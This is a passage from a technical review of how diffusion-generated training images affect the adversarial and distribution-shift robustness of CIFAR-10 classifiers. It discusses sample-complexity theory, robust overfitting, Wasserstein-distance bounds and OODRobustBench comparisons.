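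How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 does not. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy on them, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, their network was about 87% accurate on clean test images but only 47% on attacked ones, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

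Some of the additional examples don't need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into a part for ordinary accuracy and a part for the stability of predictions. The stability part, like the second term of TRADES, needs no labels. They proved that with enough unlabelled images, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

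Zhai and colleagues had in mind fresh images from the true distribution, which generated images are not. The lower limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to every learning algorithm, including one that fits a generator to its n examples and then trains on the output. In their Gaussian problem, for example, a Gaussian fitted to the n examples is centred on their average, so a classifier trained on endless samples from it would only recover that average. Sample complexity explains why more real images would help, but generated images can substitute for them only if the classifier was failing to use some of the information in the originals, or if the generator's design contains useful assumptions about images that the classifier's does not.

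### Memorising the training set

Robust overfitting is good evidence of such waste. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked robust accuracy through adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept improving throughout. Robust accuracy also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. Standard training rarely behaves like this, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

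Stopping training early recovers the peak robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that this matched almost all the improvements that other researchers had credited to new training methods, including most of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Stronger regularisation and altered images did no better than early stopping. Only a method that added unlabelled data beat early stopping, and it did so only at some points in training.

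Generated images do more than prevent the late decline. Gowal and colleagues already kept the best version of each network, and adding DDPM images still gained about 6 points. Early stopping prevents memorising, but it also ends training while the network could still learn more. With 50 million generated images, the network trains on each one only once or twice, so training can continue.

Altstidl and colleagues measured memorisation more directly in certified defences, by subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy on clean images. Generated images nearly eliminated this difference in all the networks they tested, and one million images did so about as well as ten million. Within each type of network, the larger the initial difference, the more the images helped.

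Dropout limits memorising by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Removing it from SortNet, one of the networks tested, widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, the version without dropout had the higher certified accuracy, at 41.7% compared with 41.3%. Its clean test accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.4%, so the gap must have closed because training accuracy fell. The images made SortNet memorise less and resist larger changes. In LOT, another of the networks, the gain in certified accuracy came mostly from better clean accuracy.

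These are certified networks, in which robust overfitting was never a problem, so the same explanation may not hold for adversarial training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that a larger training set can raise the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, lower it, or lower it at first and then raise it. It also cites a proof that more data can widen the difference in accuracy between adversarial and standard training. A larger training set therefore may not shrink the penalty on corrupted images.

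### How realistic must the images be?

Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images would give as robust a network as training on the true distribution. The classifier that labels the generated images must label every realistic image correctly. If the network's size is limited, the generated images must also follow the true distribution exactly.

A network of unlimited size requires much less of the generator. The generator must have some chance of producing images in every region that realistic images occupy. It must also never produce an unrealistic image that is within the attacker's perturbation limit of a realistic one and has a conflicting label. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* presented an earlier version of this argument under the heading "Randomness is Enough".

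Gowal and colleagues also trained on blurry samples drawn from a Gaussian fit to each class. These samples capture little more than the class's average image and how its colour values vary together, yet they raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The gain is probably real, since ten networks trained without generated images varied by about 0.39 points, but it is the best result from several mixing ratios, which may overstate it. Generated images apparently don't have to be realistic to help, but realistic ones help much more.

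Gowal and colleagues also took 10,000 samples from each generator and used Inception features to find each sample's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other samples. For a perfect generator, a third of these nearest neighbours would come from each group.

| Added images | Neighbour in training set (%) | In test set (%) | Among the samples (%) | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
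|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 117.6 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 75.9 | 26.4 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 15.0 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 13.8 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 2.6 | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 29.3 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 3.2 | 60.7 |

DDPM comes closest to equal thirds and helps most, even though StyleGAN2 has a better FID. DDPM samples are as likely to resemble a test image as a training image, which suggests that the model isn't merely copying its training set. By contrast, 90% of the images made by Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, have their nearest neighbour in the training set and only 4% in the test set. That may be why blending real images has done little for robust accuracy.

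In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's output as the true distribution, which let them control how well the training data matched it. They trained networks on 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images, and gradually added classes to that 1%. With all ten classes, the Wide-ResNet-70-16 was 17 points more robust than the ResNet-18. A large network can evidently learn from a few realistic images among many poor ones, while a small network needs most of its images to be realistic.

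All of these conditions concern realistic images, meaning images the true distribution can produce. If that distribution contains almost no foggy images, a generator can satisfy every condition without producing any, and the theory's guarantees then don't cover foggy test images.

### A bound on how far robustness carries over

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, approached the question from the test side: if a network is robust on generated images, how robust must it be on real ones? They measure the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the mean distance from an image x to the nearest input that h gets wrong:

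$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

Here y is the true label and d is a distance such as ℓ2. An image that h already misclassifies counts as zero.

The other ingredient is the conditional Wasserstein distance between the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃. Imagine pairing every real image with a generated image of the same class, in the way that makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible:

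$$\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim J}\,d(x,x')\Big]$$

where J ranges over all possible pairings within class y. If both distributions have the same share of each class, then for any classifier

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big|\le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. A real image's distance to the nearest error is at most its generated partner's distance to the nearest error plus the distance between the two images. The same holds with the two images swapped, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

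Under this bound, robustness on real test images is at least the robustness on the training images, minus a generalisation penalty for the limited sample and a shift penalty for sampling from the wrong distribution. With fifty thousand real images, the generalisation penalty is large and there is no shift penalty. Training on millions of generated images instead makes the generalisation penalty small but adds a shift penalty of at most cwd. Mixing in a share p of real images multiplies that limit by 1 − p, so a 20% share lowers it by only a fifth.

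The bound gives no useful guarantee when cwd is at least as large as the robustness measured on generated images, because it then implies only that robustness on real images is at least zero. This can easily happen in high dimensions. If the best pairing leaves each of the 3,072 colour values 0.01 apart (about 2.5 levels), the ℓ2 distance within a pair is 0.55, which is above the usual attack limit of 0.5. Nobody knows the true distance for CIFAR-10, because it is hard to estimate from samples. The bound held on artificial Gaussian classes, for which Sehwag and colleagues could calculate a closely related distance. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind can hold for every pair of distributions.

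Average robustness also differs from robust accuracy. A network that misclassifies half its images and has a distance of 1 on the rest has the same average robustness as one with a distance of 0.5 on every image.

The theorem also applies to clean and corrupted images, but it is uninformative there. Brightening every image by a fifth of the full range moves each image by 0.2 × √3072, or about 11, in ℓ2 distance. Robustness of around 0.5 on clean images guarantees nothing at that distance. Better generated images could reduce the distance between generated and clean images to zero without changing the distance between clean images and brightened or foggy ones.

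### Telling real and generated images apart

Since they could not compute the distance itself, Sehwag and colleagues trained networks to distinguish generated from real CIFAR-10 images while an attacker altered both. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the network's accuracy and the 50% of random guessing as the attacker's limit grows from zero. If the two kinds of image are close together, small changes are enough to make them indistinguishable, and ARC is small. They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers on a million generated images alone and tested them on real ones. These are results for four of their seven generators:

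| Training images | FID | Real or generated? Accuracy without attack (%) | ARC | Robust accuracy on real test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | | | | 48.7 |
| 1 million DDPM | 3.17 | 98.3 | 0.06 | 53.1 |
| 1 million StyleGAN | 2.92 | 99.9 | 0.32 | 45.0 |
| 1 million WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 99.9 | 1.09 | 43.5 |
| 1 million DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 99.9 | 1.55 | 32.4 |

A network can tell DDPM images from real ones 98.3% of the time, but it almost loses this ability under very small perturbations, so the differences it detects must be faint. ARC ranked all seven generators in order of usefulness, and FID did not. In theory, though, cwd is at least four times ARC, so a small ARC does not rule out a large distance and cannot support the guarantee.

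Standard training on the same DDPM images gave 94.8% clean accuracy, close to the 95.1% that Kireev and colleagues got from a standard ResNet-18 trained on real photographs. A million generated images thus roughly matched 50,000 real ones in standard training and beat them by 4.4 points in adversarial training. The settings differ, but these results fit the explanation that generated images help mainly by supplying additional examples that only robust learning needs.

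Images from newer generators can also be distinguished from real photographs. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears by captioning each one and giving the captions to four current text-to-image models. A classifier separated the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, although many of the generated ones look like photographs to a person. This suggests that real and generated images occupy largely separate regions of image space.

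The separation between generated and real images matters because training a classifier on one region need not constrain its behavior in the other. Odunlami and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated images and nearly always wrong on real ones, however small the Wasserstein distance between them. They built such classifiers by training on correctly labeled generated images and real images with inverted labels. These classifiers misclassified up to 99.25% of real images and at most 0.5% of generated ones.

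This does not contradict the bound from Sehwag and colleagues. A classifier that gives opposite answers to neighbouring real and generated images makes errors very close to both, so its average robustness is tiny on both distributions. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's output can change, and adversarial training encourages much the same behaviour. An adversarially trained network should therefore largely ignore the faint traces that mark an image as generated. This may be one reason generated images suit adversarial training.

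Ordinary training does not produce the perverse classifiers. Across 90 networks trained in the standard way, error on generated images predicted error on real ones with an r² of up to 0.92. The evidence also comes from general text-to-image models and eight ImageNet classes, so it may not apply to CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10.

### What changes inside the network

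Huang and colleagues looked for an effect of generated images on the features a classifier computes just before it chooses a label. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these features vary most, and kept only the top few. They then counted how many directions a CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet-28-10 needs to retain 99% of its clean accuracy, and how many give the highest robust accuracy.

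| Training | Components for clean accuracy | Components for best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment to a diffusion model | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

Generated images cut the number of components needed for clean accuracy from 14 to 11. The centres of ten classes can spread over only nine directions, so nearly all the components the network uses serve to separate the classes. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at nine components and declined as more were added, presumably because attacks exploit the less important directions. With generated images, the network can keep all 11 components that serve clean accuracy without losing robust accuracy.

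Huang and colleagues interpret this as a compact representation that generalises well. They also found that training with generated images makes ImageNet features easier to break down into a few active parts. However, a drop of three components is modest, and, as they note, a compact representation could equally come from easier training images.

The source cited for the claim that generated images are easier to classify is *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which scored EDM images with a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. It ranked each image by the probability the classifier gave to the class it was meant to show, and discarded the lowest fifth. This filtering itself makes the remaining images easier to classify. Wang and colleagues filtered only their one-million-image set, so their larger sets should contain more of the difficult images.

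Robustness to corruptions depends a good deal on whether the generated images are easy to classify. A network trained on clear, typical images of frogs may learn compact features that work well on similar images but badly on foggy ones.

### Two predictions for corrupted images

These explanations lead to two different expectations. If the generator only fills in the clean distribution, shifted accuracy should rise only as far as clean accuracy does. CIFAR-10 has few images with fog or very low contrast, and a faithful generator produces them just as rarely. Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows fog, or five in all. A set of 50 million generated images would then contain about 5,000 foggy ones, but their share of each batch would be no larger, and all of them would derive from the same five originals. The attack used in training is also unchanged, so whatever makes an adversarially trained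 network classify foggy images poorly would remain.

The other view is that more varied training images lead a network to learn more general features. A network that cannot memorise its images has to rely on properties that many of them share, and some of those properties might remain visible in fog. Generated images also differ slightly from real ones, so a network trained on both has already been exposed to a change of distribution. If that exposure helps, accuracy on shifted images should rise more than clean accuracy would predict.

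Let c be clean accuracy, s shifted accuracy and f(c) the shifted accuracy that the trend across many models predicts. Generated images change effective robustness by

$$\Delta e=(s_1-s_0)-\big(f(c_1)-f(c_0)\big)$$

with subscript 1 for training with generated images and 0 for training without. The first view predicts a Δe near zero and the second a positive one. For example, suppose clean accuracy rises from 88% to 93% and the trend gains 1.2 points for every point of clean accuracy. The trend then predicts a rise of 6 points on corrupted images. An actual rise from 78% to 84% would favour the first view, and a rise from 78% to 87%, with Δe = +3, the second.

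An average over all corruptions could mislead, because generated images also raise robust accuracy. By the geometric argument from Ford and colleagues, pushing errors farther from clean images should reduce mistakes under Gaussian noise, whether or not the features have become more general. A gain above the trend on noise alone is therefore weak evidence for the second view. Fog, contrast and newly collected photographs provide a better test:

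| Test images | If the generator only fills in the clean distribution | If variety yields more general features |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | Accuracy rises along the trend | Accuracy rises above the trend |
| Fog and low contrast | Accuracy rises along the trend for that corruption | Accuracy rises above that trend |
| Noise | Accuracy may rise above the trend because errors lie farther away | Accuracy rises above the trend |

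Neither view is enough to predict how the corruption penalty will change, because the penalty also depends on how much generated images help standard training. Adversarially trained networks start with lower clean accuracy, so they have more room to improve. If generated images raise both clean and corrupted accuracy by 5 points for an adversarially trained network but by only half a point for a standard one, the penalty shrinks by 4.5 points, even if both networks stay on the trend.

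Shifted accuracy could also rise by less than the trend predicts. That would count against both views. It would suggest that the generated images are too clean or too typical, so the network improves on ordinary test images but gains little on unusual ones.

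## Accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images, with and without generated data

Generated images raise the shifted accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by about as much as they raise clean accuracy. In the closest published comparison, adding 100 million DDPM images raised accuracy by 3.5 points on the original test set and 3.7 points on shifted images. Networks trained on EDM images are more accurate on both, and their shifted accuracy is about one point above the trend for adversarially trained networks, but most of that gap disappears when the trend is fitted with a curve instead of a straight line. Nearly all of these results use a score that combines corrupted images with newly collected ones, so they are weak evidence about corruptions alone.

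### How OODRobustBench scores a network

Croce and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy also tend to be more accurate on three shifted test sets, but they compared only a few dozen networks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, and most of the others on ImageNet. They took 187 networks from RobustBench and other publications and trained the rest themselves, using 20 architectures.

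They tested each CIFAR-10 network on the usual 15 corruption types at five severities and on four other test sets:

- CIFAR-10.1, 2,000 new photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came;
- CIFAR-10.2, another 2,000 test photographs from the same collection;
- CINIC, ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted into the CIFAR-10 classes;
- CIFAR-10-R, shrunken artistic renditions of objects, covering eight of the ten classes because the source has no aeroplanes or horses.

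The overall score s is the average of two averages:

$$s=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5}a_{ij}+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_k\right)$$

Here a_ij is the accuracy on corruption type i at severity j, and a_k is the accuracy on the k-th of the four other sets. Each of those four sets has a weight of 1/8 in the score, and each corruption type has a weight of 1/30. An 8-point gain on CIFAR-10-R alone therefore raises the score by 1 point, while the same gain on fog alone raises it by less than 0.3.

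The combined score can be far below CIFAR-10-C accuracy. One Wide-ResNet-70-16 has a combined score of 66.98% but scores 76.37% on CIFAR-10-C. In the rest of this section, "shifted accuracy" means the combined score unless CIFAR-10-C is specified.

Li and colleagues also attacked the shifted images, both corrupted and newly collected, to measure robust accuracy. This takes 80 rounds of attacks per network, which would be too slow with AutoAttack. They used MM5 instead, which is about 32 times faster and gives results that differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

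For most shifts, accuracy on the shifted test set is close to a linear function of accuracy on the original one, with an R² above 0.9. The fit is weaker for CIFAR-10-R, noise, fog and contrast. Li and colleagues measure effective robustness relative to a line fitted to adversarially trained networks, so a positive value means that a network does better on shifted images than other adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy. It does not show how the network compares with standard-trained ones.

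### One architecture with three kinds of training data

The most useful comparison in the benchmark is between three Wide-ResNet-70-16 networks, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. One was trained without extra images, one with generated images and one with external photographs.

| Extra images | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Difference (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
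|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 66.98 | 18.31 | −0.56 |
| Generated (DDPM) | 88.74 | 70.68 | 18.06 | −0.08 |
| External photographs | 91.10 | 73.24 | 17.86 | +0.26 |

The generated images added 3.45 points of clean accuracy and 3.70 points of shifted accuracy, so the gap between the two shrank by only 0.25 points. External photographs raised both accuracies further, but the gap still shrank by less than half a point.

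Effective robustness rose by 0.48 points with generated images. The trend line predicts a gain of 3.22 points in shifted accuracy from the improvement in clean accuracy alone, which is 87% of the actual gain. For external photographs, the line predicts 5.44 of the 6.26 points gained, also 87%. With both generated and real images, most of the gain in shifted accuracy therefore accompanies higher clean accuracy.

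The three training recipes match only roughly. Li and colleagues credit all three networks to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). But the model list by Croce and colleagues shows that the scores of the network trained with generated images match those of a network Gowal and colleagues published a year later. The architecture is the same, but the length of training probably differs. Gowal and colleagues trained the later network for 2,000 epochs, long enough for a network without extra images to overfit badly. The gain of 0.48 points could come from the generated images, the longer training they make possible, or some other change between the two papers.

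The comparison also lacks standard-trained networks, so it cannot show whether the corruption penalty changed.

### Where the EDM networks lie

Li and colleagues list effective robustness for only some of their networks, and those trained on EDM images are not among them. The trend line is easy to recover, however. Subtracting effective robustness from shifted accuracy gives the value the line predicts, such as 66.98 + 0.56 = 67.54% for the network without extra images. The three predictions in the table above fit

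$$\text{shifted accuracy}\approx 0.936\times\text{clean accuracy}-12.3$$

with both accuracies in percent. The same formula reproduces the predictions for 21 other CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark's tables to within about 0.02 points, so it is almost certainly the line that Li and colleagues used.

The larger EDM network from Wang and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, for which the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 75.0%. The benchmark lists 76.0%. Their smaller network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, is 0.8 points above the line.

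Two other networks in the benchmark were trained with the same kind of images. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023), which Huang and colleagues count among the works that follow the Wang recipe, changes the loss function, and its network lies 0.8 points above the line. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called DyART. It estimates how far each correctly classified image lies from the decision boundary and pushes the boundary away, with most weight on the closest images. It uses no fixed perturbation limit in training. With generated images from Wang and colleagues, the DyART network reached 93.69% clean accuracy and lies about 1.8 points above the line.

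These distances are estimates; Li and colleagues did not publish them. The benchmark's main table truncates accuracies to one decimal place, so each estimate could be off by about 0.1 points.

Training aimed at corruptions can produce distances much larger than one point. Two networks from the top of the RobustBench corruption ranking have effective robustness of +4.0 and +5.4 on the same scale, although they have almost no robust accuracy.

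The larger EDM network has an error rate of 6.8% on clean images, less than half the 14.7% of the network trained without extra images. On shifted images, the error rate falls by only about a quarter, from 33.0% to 24.0%. The two drops are similar in percentage points, but the EDM network's error rate is more than three times as high on shifted images as on clean ones, compared with just over twice as high for the network without extra images.

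### A straight trend or a curved one

The extra point may come from fitting a straight line to a curved trend rather than from a special benefit of EDM images. A network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained on external photographs, has a clean accuracy of 92.23% and also lies 0.8 points above the line. Published networks with low clean accuracy tend to fall below the line and those with high clean accuracy above it, whatever extra data they used. This pattern would be expected if the true trend curves upwards.

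The fit also depends mostly on other kinds of networks. Li and colleagues trained most of the networks in the benchmark themselves, and 557 of these remained even after the weakest were removed. They are usually less accurate than the published networks, so the fitted line may not be right at 93% accuracy.

Li and colleagues fitted their lines to raw accuracies. They note that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), an earlier study of standard-trained networks, applied a nonlinear transformation before fitting to make such relationships straighter. A common choice is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as larger than one from 50% to 51%.

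A rough check is to draw a line on this transformed scale through just two of the Wide-ResNet-70-16 networks, the one without extra images and the one with external photographs. With accuracies written as fractions, this gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx 0.607\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})-0.197$$

On the ordinary scale, this is a curve that gets steeper as clean accuracy rises. The next table compares networks against both trends. The first and fourth networks define the curve, so their distance from it is zero.

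| Network | Extra images | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Distance from line (points) | Distance from curve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 66.98 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | DDPM | 88.74 | 70.68 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | EDM | 93.25 | 76.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | External, 2020 | 91.10 | 73.24 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | External, 2021 | 92.23 | 74.8 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
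| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | EDM | 92.44 | 75.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, DyART | EDM | 93.69 | 77.2 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

Measured against the curve, both networks from Wang and colleagues lose their advantage, and DyART keeps only about a quarter of its advantage. Two networks are far too few to establish the right curve, and a proper test would refit all 557 on the transformed scale. But the check shows that the extra point depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The safer reading is that generated images improve shifted accuracy about as much as expected from the gain in clean accuracy, plus at most a point or so.

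### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Accuracy gains under attack carry over less well to shifted images. DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 9.0 points on the original test set (from 57.24% to 66.24%) but by 6.9 points on shifted images (from 35.90% to 42.76%). External photographs raised it by almost the same amounts, 8.8 and 6.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that real photographs have no clear advantage over generated ones on shifted images.

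The trend line for robust accuracy, recovered in the same way, is

$$\text{shifted robust accuracy}\approx 0.713\times\text{robust accuracy}-5.2$$

Robust accuracy on shifted images rises by about 0.7 points for each additional point on the original test set. Extending this linear trend to 100% on the original test set gives 66% on shifted images, which Li and colleagues report as the limit for current methods on CIFAR-10. The network trained with DDPM images is 0.7 points above the trend line, and the network trained without extra images is 0.3 points above it.

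The EDM networks fall below the line. The larger one has a robust accuracy of 70.7% on the original images and 44.4% on shifted ones, about 0.8 points below the line. Its robust accuracy is 4.5 points higher than the DDPM network's on the original test set but only about 1.7 points higher on shifted images. The smaller network is about 0.5 points below the line, and DyART is about 1.3 points below.

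Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack:

| Wide-ResNet-70-16 trained with | Original images (%) | Shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra images | 67 | 54 |
| DDPM images | 75 | 60 |
| EDM images | 76 | 58 |

The larger EDM network's accuracy on the shifted images is about 5 percentage points higher than the DDPM network's, but an attacker can change a slightly larger share of its correct answers. Many of the newly correct images may lie close to a decision boundary. The two networks also come from different papers with different settings, including label smoothing, which could affect these results.

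Li and colleagues also tested the networks against attacks not used in training, such as colour changes and small shape distortions. Average accuracy under six such attacks rose from 29.4% without extra images to 33.7% with DDPM images and 35.8% with EDM images. These attacks use the original test images, so they test a different kind of robustness from the shifts above, but the gains are again smaller.

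### Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks

The ℓ2 networks provide a second comparison. All five below are Wide-ResNet-70-16 networks.

| Extra images | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Difference (points) | Robust (%) | Robust, shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.89 | 74.71 | 16.2 | 74.51 | 52.20 |
| DDPM | 92.41 | 75.95 | 16.5 | 80.42 | 56.82 |
| EDM | 95.54 | 80.04 | 15.5 | 84.97 | 60.83 |
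| External, 2020 | 94.74 | 78.78 | 16.0 | 80.56 | 56.18 |
| External, 2021 | 95.74 | 79.90 | 15.8 | 82.36 | 57.94 |

With DDPM images, shifted accuracy rose 1.2 points and clean accuracy rose 1.5. With EDM images, the gains were 5.3 and 4.7 points. The EDM network and the better of the two networks trained with external photographs have nearly the same clean accuracy, and their shifted accuracies differ by only 0.14 points. At equal clean accuracy, whether the extra images are generated or real seems to make little difference to shifted accuracy.

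Robust accuracy again improved less on shifted images than on original ones, but the gap was smaller than for the ℓ∞ networks. The EDM network gained 10.5 points on the original test set and 8.6 on shifted images. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was 2.9 points higher than that of the best network trained with external photographs.

The choice of attack in training also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on EDM images, once against ℓ∞ attacks and once against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 version is about 4 points more accurate on shifted images, but only 2.3 points more accurate on clean ones. Switching to the ℓ2 attack would improve accuracy on shifted images more than replacing DDPM images with slightly better ones.

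### CIFAR-10-C accuracy alone

There is less evidence about accuracy on corrupted images alone. As of August 2025, RobustBench's corruption ranking listed six adversarially trained networks from *Uncovering the Limits* and *Fixing Data Augmentation*, none of which were trained on generated images. It did not list the networks from Gowal and colleagues (2021), Wang and colleagues or Bartoldson and colleagues.

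Other work has the same gap. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024), a typical example, reports CIFAR-10-C results only for networks trained on the original images. For networks trained with generated images, it reports only clean and adversarial accuracy.

If a network's CIFAR-10-C accuracy is known, its average accuracy on the four other test sets can still be calculated, because the combined score is the mean of these two numbers. The last column below gives this average, which is twice the combined score minus the CIFAR-10-C accuracy. All the adversarially trained networks are Wide-ResNet-70-16.

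| Training | Extra images | Clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Combined score (%) | Other four sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78 | 73.46 | not listed | unknown |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.29 | 76.37 | 66.98 | 57.6 |
| ℓ∞ | External, 2020 | 91.10 | 81.84 | 73.24 | 64.6 |
| ℓ∞ | External, 2021 | 92.23 | 82.82 | 74.8 | about 67 |
| ℓ∞ | DDPM | 88.74 | not listed | 70.68 | unknown |
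| ℓ∞ | EDM | 93.25 | not listed | 76.0 | unknown |
| ℓ2 | None | 90.90 | 84.90 | 74.71 | 64.5 |
| ℓ2 | External, 2020 | 94.74 | 87.68 | 78.78 | 69.9 |
| ℓ2 | External, 2021 | 95.74 | 88.23 | 79.90 | 71.6 |
| ℓ2 | EDM | 95.54 | not listed | 80.04 | unknown |

The difference between clean and combined accuracy is nearly constant because two opposite changes largely cancel out. In the ℓ∞ networks from 2020, external photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points, CIFAR-10-C accuracy by 5.5 and accuracy on the other four sets by about 7. The corruption gap widened slightly, from 8.9 to 9.3 points, while the gap on newly collected and restyled images narrowed. The same pattern is clearer in the ℓ2 networks, where the corruption gap grew from 6.0 points to 7.1 with the 2020 recipe and to 7.5 with the 2021 one.

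Results on CIFAR-100 are similar. According to Croce and colleagues, external photographs raised a Wide-ResNet-70-16's clean accuracy by 8.3 points and its accuracy on corrupted images by 6.5 points.

If generated images have the same effect as external photographs, they should leave the corruption gap about the same or widen it a little. However, external photographs may have an advantage on the other four sets, because many networks with external data used pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, also the source of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Generated images lack this advantage, so their gains could be split differently between corruptions and the other sets.

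Assuming the same split, the missing CIFAR-10-C accuracies would be roughly 80% for the DDPM network and 84% or 85% for the larger ℓ∞ EDM network. Both would be well above the 73.5% of the standard-trained network in the table, which adversarial training beats by 2.9 points even without extra images. But the standard-trained network is smaller and was trained without generated images, so these differences do not properly measure the corruption penalty.

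Readers can easily replace these estimates with measurements. The weights of the DDPM and EDM networks are public, and the RobustBench software can load a network and the CIFAR-10-C images in a few lines of code.

### Other explanations for the differences

The effects on effective robustness are small enough that other training choices, such as augmentation, could produce them. In Li and colleagues' comparison of Wide-ResNet-34-10 networks, replacing ordinary random cropping with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen image change such as a rotation or colour shift, raised effective robustness from −0.58 to +0.73 points. This 1.31-point gain is nearly three times the 0.48 points associated with DDPM images, and clean accuracy changed by less than half a point. CutMix, which some of the networks with generated images used, barely changed effective robustness in the same comparison.

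Architecture matters about as much. With the same random cropping, a vision transformer had an effective robustness of +0.86 points, 1.4 points above the Wide-ResNet-34-10. Making a Wide-ResNet larger has little effect. Across three trained on DDPM images with the recipe from *Fixing Data Augmentation*, effective robustness rose from −0.10 to +0.11 points as the number of weights grew from 36 million to 415 million. The Wide-ResNet-70-16 comparisons keep the architecture the same, but those between EDM and DDPM networks still don't separate the effect of image quality from the effects of labels, augmentation and other settings.

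The training method can matter more than any of these. DyART and the smaller network from Wang and colleagues share an architecture and a source of generated images, but DyART is 2.2 points more accurate on shifted images and 3.4 points less robust under AutoAttack. DyART's loss includes an ordinary classification term on clean images, and the method may simply balance accuracy and robustness differently. Xu and colleagues also trained DyART without generated images, reaching 85.55% clean accuracy, but the benchmark's published tables do not include that version. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of DyART's position above the line comes from the generated images.

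Training length is harder to rule out, because the benchmark has no pair of networks that differ only in the number of epochs. Testing whether varied images produce more general features would require comparing networks trained for the same time, each at its best point in training.

Each entry in these comparisons is also a single trained network, and a one-point change on CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2 is only 20 images. Individual runs can also go wrong in ways that can't be seen from clean accuracy. Li and colleagues found one Wide-ResNet-28-10, trained on generated images with a method called helper-based adversarial training, whose robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9. A smaller network trained with the same method and generated images did not have this problem, so they suspect the particular implementation or training run. With variation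 like this, a half-point difference between two networks is weak evidence. The rise of several points in both clean and shifted accuracy is stronger evidence because it appears with both kinds of attack and with several recipes.

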